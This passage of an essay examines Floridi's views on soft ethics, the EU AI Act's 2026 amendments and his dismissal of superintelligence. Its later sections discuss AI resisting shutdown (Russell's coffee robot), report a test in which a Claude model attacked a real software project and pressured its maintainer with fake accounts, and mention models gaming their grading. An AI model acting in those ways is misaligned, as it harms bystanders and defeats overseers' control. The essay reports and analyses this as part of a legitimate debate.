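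Kriebitz and Lütge write that AI4People and the expert group had a "strong effect" on the European approach, but they cite only a two-page article about adapting to AI at work. In their own analysis, which is more informative, many of the safeguards for high-risk systems come from the debate on AI ethics, while fundamental rights guided the choice of which uses to ban or treat as high-risk. *Making sense of data ethics* describes European ethics initiatives as open-ended spaces of negotiation that complement laws such as the GDPR. Because so many people took part in these negotiations, it is hard to credit the result to any one philosopher.

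### Does soft ethics suit industry?

Some critics think voluntary ethics mainly helps companies delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group with Floridi, called its guidelines "ethics washing" in April 2019. He complained that industry had dominated the group and that the group had dropped the "red lines" he helped draft, including one against social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

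In his 2018 article, Floridi says he co-chaired work on a data ethics framework for the British Cabinet Office and contributed to a report for the EU's data protection supervisor. He also discloses that Google funded the research, and declares no conflict of interest. Google had earlier appointed him to its advisory council on the "right to be forgotten", and in 2019 named him to an AI ethics council that it dissolved within days.

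A technology company would have liked at least one passage in the article. Floridi drew from a House of Lords report the lesson that fostering an ethical approach within current legislation may be preferable to promoting new laws. He also recommends soft ethics to organisations for its "dual advantage", which he puts in the companion piece as "those who spend more spend less". It helps them find opportunities that the public will accept and avoid costly scandals.

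None of this shows that Google's money shaped his views, and his own warning about ethics lobbying describes the abuse that concerns his critics. The weakness of the argument is that the dual advantage gives a company a reason to behave well only where good behaviour pays. If the advertisements at three in the morning sell a lot of sleep remedies and nobody complains, the company has no such reason to stop. Metzinger's red line on social scoring eventually came from legislation, and the ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

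### The AI Act in late 2026

The book leaves most geopolitics to a planned volume, *The Politics of Information*, but Floridi argued for a stronger European project in his 2025 Public Seminar interview. He thinks the big technology companies face too little competition, so Europe should build alternatives. He also sees the EU's slowness as a strength, because he thinks no other democratic body can plan legislation over five or ten years. He considers economic growth one priority among several, including rights, education, welfare and the environment.

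The AI Act has since tested this faith in planning. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk ones and requires transparency for others. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But by then the EU had postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems through its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The table gives the regulation's main changes.

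| Subject | Original Act | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Organisations must ensure it | Organisations must take measures to support it |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias | Open to providers of high-risk systems | Also open to other providers and to users of AI systems, if strictly necessary |
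| AI that makes intimate images without consent | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The delay happened because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

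### What happens to soft ethics when the law gets weaker?

Under the original timetable, a company that sells software for sorting job applications would by now have to manage the software's risks, check its data for bias and provide for human oversight. It now has until December 2027, although privacy and discrimination law still apply. Until then, under Floridi's scheme, these tasks belong to soft ethics rather than compliance. The company has the same moral reasons to check its data as before, but a rival can skip the work and charge less. Mittelstadt's evidence on unenforced codes of ethics suggests that few companies will do the work voluntarily.

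Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Floridi's concern about underuse partly supports her view, since useful systems may stay off the market if companies cannot work out how to meet their duties. A short delay while the standards bodies finish their work is therefore defensible. Softening the duty to train staff is harder to defend on those grounds, because people who don't understand a system are more likely both to misuse it and to avoid it.

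The proposed changes to privacy law may matter more to Floridi, who chose the GDPR as his test case. The Commission's package of November 2025 covers the GDPR as well as the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), would weaken data protection and free up personal data for training AI. It is not yet law. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complained the wider deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far.

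Suppose the final law allowed the sleep company to train a model on its users' records without asking them. Soft ethics could still recommend asking, even though the law no longer required it. A user who thought the change unjust would want the old rule back, and arguing for that is hard ethics. Floridi's framework allows both responses, but it provides no way to tell how much worse a law can get before relying on companies' goodwill becomes the mistake he warns against in Russia or China.

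## Why does Floridi dismiss superintelligence, and how good are his reasons?

Floridi dismisses superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses humans in all intellectual activities, as science fiction. He doesn't expect AI to escape human control by becoming cleverer than people, and his ethics is about what companies, governments and users do with it.

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention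 people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### A chapter that left the book

Floridi first attacked this idea in 2015, in the newsletter article *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He reworked it for the magazine Aeon in 2016 as *Should we be afraid of AI?* and published the fullest version in 2022 as *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. The 2022 article was probably a chapter cut from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It mentions a Churchill quotation from "the preface to this book", which appears in the preface of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Floridi also says there that reviewers recommended removing several short chapters, which he put online.

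None of the thirteen remaining chapters is about superintelligence. In the preface Floridi calls futurologists "the new astrologers", but he makes a prediction himself. He expects the gap between agency and intelligence to keep widening as AI becomes more successful. That prediction fits the worry about superintelligence better than he acknowledges.

### Two churches

Floridi describes the debate as a quarrel between two churches. Singularitarians take their name from the "singularity", the moment when superintelligence arrives, and he attributes three dogmas to them: that superintelligence is coming, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. In 2015 he worded the first dogma as saying that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. By 2022 he had reworded it as "likely or at least not impossible", a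 far weaker claim that he accepts himself.

The other church, the AItheists, holds that computers only manipulate symbols and that manipulating symbols can never be thought. AItheists conclude that AI raises no problems and that people can enjoy their gadgets without worry. Floridi places John Searle in this church, although he endorses Searle's argument about symbols and meaning and says in the 2015 article that he agrees with much of Searle's AItheism. He rejects the AItheists' conclusion because machines that understand nothing can still change people's work, their privacy and the way they see themselves.

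That is a good objection to the AItheists, but it also applies to Floridi. In the 2022 article he repeats his comparison with the dishwasher and infers that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". Like the AItheists, he argues from AI's lack of intelligence, though they conclude that AI poses no problem and he concludes only that it doesn't pose the biggest one. He needs a further reason to think that agency without intelligence can disrupt a labour market but could never overpower the people who set it going.

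### Does the worry depend on understanding?

Good's definition concerns what a machine can do, as do the best-known recent arguments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. He argues that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

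The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the second point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. It only needs to be good at working out which actions lead to coffee, and it can do this without any wish to live or dislike of its owner.

In Floridi's vocabulary, Bostrom and Russell are describing agents that lack intelligence but are so capable that people can't correct them. Floridi himself expects machines to perform some tasks that are "beyond our abilities". He says that any disagreement about whether to call this thinking is merely linguistic, but then the danger is the same whichever word we use. He cites Bostrom's and Russell's books in a footnote and recommends a critical review of them, but doesn't answer their arguments.

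### Teapots and vampires

Floridi accepts that humanity would be in deep trouble if ultraintelligence appeared, but adds that it would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. So the disagreement is about how likely superintelligence is.

When people say that superintelligence could happen, Floridi replies that this "could" means only that the idea contains no contradiction. In that sense, an unknown relative could also have just left you $10 million. He borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to find, orbits the sun. Nobody can disprove the claim, but that is no reason to believe it.

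Floridi is right that mere possibility is a weak reason to take superintelligence seriously. A colleague once told him that people had wrongly thought flying impossible, so we should take the singularity seriously too. Floridi pointed out that the same argument would apply equally to becoming immortal. The Next Web (2016) made a similar mistake in a hostile reply to one of his articles. It argued that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen, and that Moore's law made this common sense.

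But the teapot is a poor comparison for superintelligence. Nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit around the sun, whereas several well-funded companies are trying to build superintelligence and have made some progress, so it would be unwise to rule it out. Floridi also compares preparing for superintelligence to carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. This assumes that the probability of superintelligence is close to zero, which is what he has to show.

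### Is there a route from here?

Floridi says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that something in present or foreseeable computer science makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. He gives several reasons for thinking there is no such evidence.

One of Floridi's reasons is that we understand very little about how our own brains work, and so have no idea how to engineer true AI. This fits badly with his own dishwasher comparison. If a machine can match a human result by a different process, a company doesn't need to understand the brain to build a machine that designs better machines. He also says that nobody can explain how a "conscious, intelligent, empathic entity" might emerge from a computer. That may be true, but Good's machine doesn't need to be conscious or empathic.

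The more serious reason is that AI's existing successes may not lead to superintelligence. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) compares them to climbing a tree to reach the moon, since the climb ends at the treetop. His robot vacuum cleaner will clean floors better every year, he writes, but will never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

This was a reasonable view of AI in 2016, when the program that beat the world chess champion could do nothing else. It is less reasonable now that one language model can write software, translate a contract and plan a holiday, without developers having needed a separate breakthrough for each skill. Such a model is still far from surpassing people in all intellectual activities, but its range of skills, together with the mathematical proofs of October 2026, is the kind of evidence Floridi asked for.

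### The aubergine bet

Floridi proposed using Turing's test to check whether AI was getting closer. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018.

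Floridi won the bet comfortably. In the 2015 competition, a judge asked, if a car could not fit in a parking space "because it was too small", which was too small, the car or the space. The program that took that year's consolation prize answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. In 2022 Floridi called the Turing Test a very low bar that no AI had ever cleared, and he wrote "Forget passing the Turing Test" in his March 2023 editorial on language models.

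Two years later, a model passed the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised experiments in which judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They were therefore right 27% of the time, well below the 70% maximum Turing had predicted for five-minute conversations.

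The experiments also support Floridi's complaint that the judges sometimes fail the test themselves. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, passed for human in 23% of its conversations, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o did without persona instructions.

Floridi had always said that passing was necessary but not sufficient for a form of intelligence. He compares it to a driving test, which an unsafe driver may still pass. So the result doesn't refute his view that these systems understand nothing. But he had used the long record of failure to argue that AI was making no progress, and he can no longer make that argument.

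### Turkeys, curves and zeros

Singularitarians often appeal to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answers that the law is about computing power, not intelligence, and that exponential growth often levels off. He illustrates the second point with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014, and at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years. The arithmetic is about right, since the same growth rate gives a turkey of roughly 128 pounds in 2164.

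Floridi suggests that AI may follow an S-shaped curve instead. The standard formula for one is

size at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as K × e^(r(t − m)), which is plain exponential growth. Suppose the ceiling is ten times higher and the midpoint comes later by ln(10)/r, which is about 3.3 years for something that doubles every year. The early part of the curve then looks the same as before.

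Early data therefore can't show where growth will stop. This counts against anyone who extrapolates to superintelligence, but it also means Floridi can't infer that the ceiling is below human ability. With turkeys, we have other reasons to expect a low ceiling, such as the strength of their legs. In chess, the ceiling turned out to be well above the best human players.

Good argued that each machine would design a better one, rather than extrapolating a trend. A stronger objection than the turkeys is that the total improvement might be limited. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the previous one. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20 points. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total has no limit. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably"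 follow, but his definition allows either case.

Floridi's other mathematical argument is that today's machines have zero intelligence, like an abacus, and adding zeros gives only zero. But a single brain cell presumably understands nothing either, and people, who have billions of them, do understand things. Floridi could answer that brain cells produce meaning in a way that computer parts can't, but that would repeat Searle's argument, and the arithmetic adds nothing to it.

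### The best reply open to Floridi

Floridi could make a better case against superintelligence from enveloping, the reshaping of environments to suit machines. Carmakers, for example, build factories around their industrial robots. He has also described a chess program that would keep playing after a fire alarm until the building burned down. If every machine depends on an environment that people maintain, no machine will surpass people at everything, and people can always stop maintaining that environment.

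This is a good argument about robots, and it may explain why AI has improved faster in software than in housework. It is weaker for programs that work through computers, because people have already built the environment those programs need, for their own purposes. Banks, laboratories and power companies rely on text and code, which language models can read and write. A society could in principle switch off these systems to stop a program, but doing so would badly disrupt the society itself.

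A test in July 2026 shows what a model can do in that environment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The attack would have affected the maintainer in much the same way whether or not the model understood the word "harmful".

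Floridi says that the problem is H.A.L., "humanity at large", rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The incident partly supports him, since the testers had left internet access on and switched some safeguards off. His earlier example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter after 16 hours because users had taught it to praise Hitler. He compared it to a paper towel that soaks up whatever people spill, but that comparison doesn't fit a system that creates fake accounts. People's carelessness and a system's conduct can both contribute to an accident, and addressing either would help. Still, one incident in a test is far from proof that AI could escape human control altogether.

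### Is it a distraction?

Floridi's moral objection is that superintelligence is a rich-world preoccupation. He cites a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which found that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation. He considers it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while this continues, and thinks climate change is the biggest existential threat.

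As an argument about priorities, this also counts against most philosophy, including Floridi's work on chess and football, since none of that improves sanitation. The claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from AI's present harms is more interesting, and researchers can test it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms throughout.

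This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion, but weaker evidence about governments and research funders, who have fixed budgets and may have to choose between the two concerns. Even then, the concerns can overlap. For example, a test that finds a model attacking a stranger's software project is useful both to people worried about ordinary cybercrime and to people worried about a takeover.

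### Astrology and forecasts

Floridi's view has hardened since ChatGPT appeared. In the Public Seminar interview (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis 2025), he says the singularity is "akin to astrology". He thinks ignoring the idea is risky, because people who expect AI to run the world may stop thinking critically. But he also thinks a serious debate would lend it credibility, as when an astrophysicist agrees to debate an astrologer. So he recommends jokes, for example about how AI struggles with simple tasks.

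Philosophers have not generally taken this advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* includes superintelligence among its main themes. Jokes about AI systems failing at simple tasks also become harder to make as the systems improve, and the jokes don't help people notice when they are no longer true.

Floridi has a stronger point about motives. He wrote in the 2015 article that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with financial reasons to say yes. In the interview he fears a future closer to *Brave New World* than to *1984*, in which a few unaccountable companies decide what contented consumers watch, buy and believe. Such companies may benefit when people think their products are about to become all-powerful. This is a reason to discount what they say about superintelligence, but it doesn't weaken the arguments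 of Good, Bostrom or Russell.

He also complains that Singularitarians choose dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. That isn't true of Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. According to Forbes Australia ("'Sock puppets'", November 2026), Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A system can game its grading without understanding anything in Floridi's sense.

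Other forecasters expect slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute polled them in April and May, before the October proofs, and the milestone is less demanding than Good's.

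These dates make Christiano's warning look extreme, but they give little support to Floridi's dismissal of superintelligence. In the 2022 article, Floridi criticises experts who say that a machine like the Terminator is "not yet" possible or won't be "for a long time". If they were right, he writes, we should panic immediately. One survey is too little evidence to justify panic, but 2050 is within the working life of today's students. Someone who reads his book at 20 in 2026 will be 44 by then.
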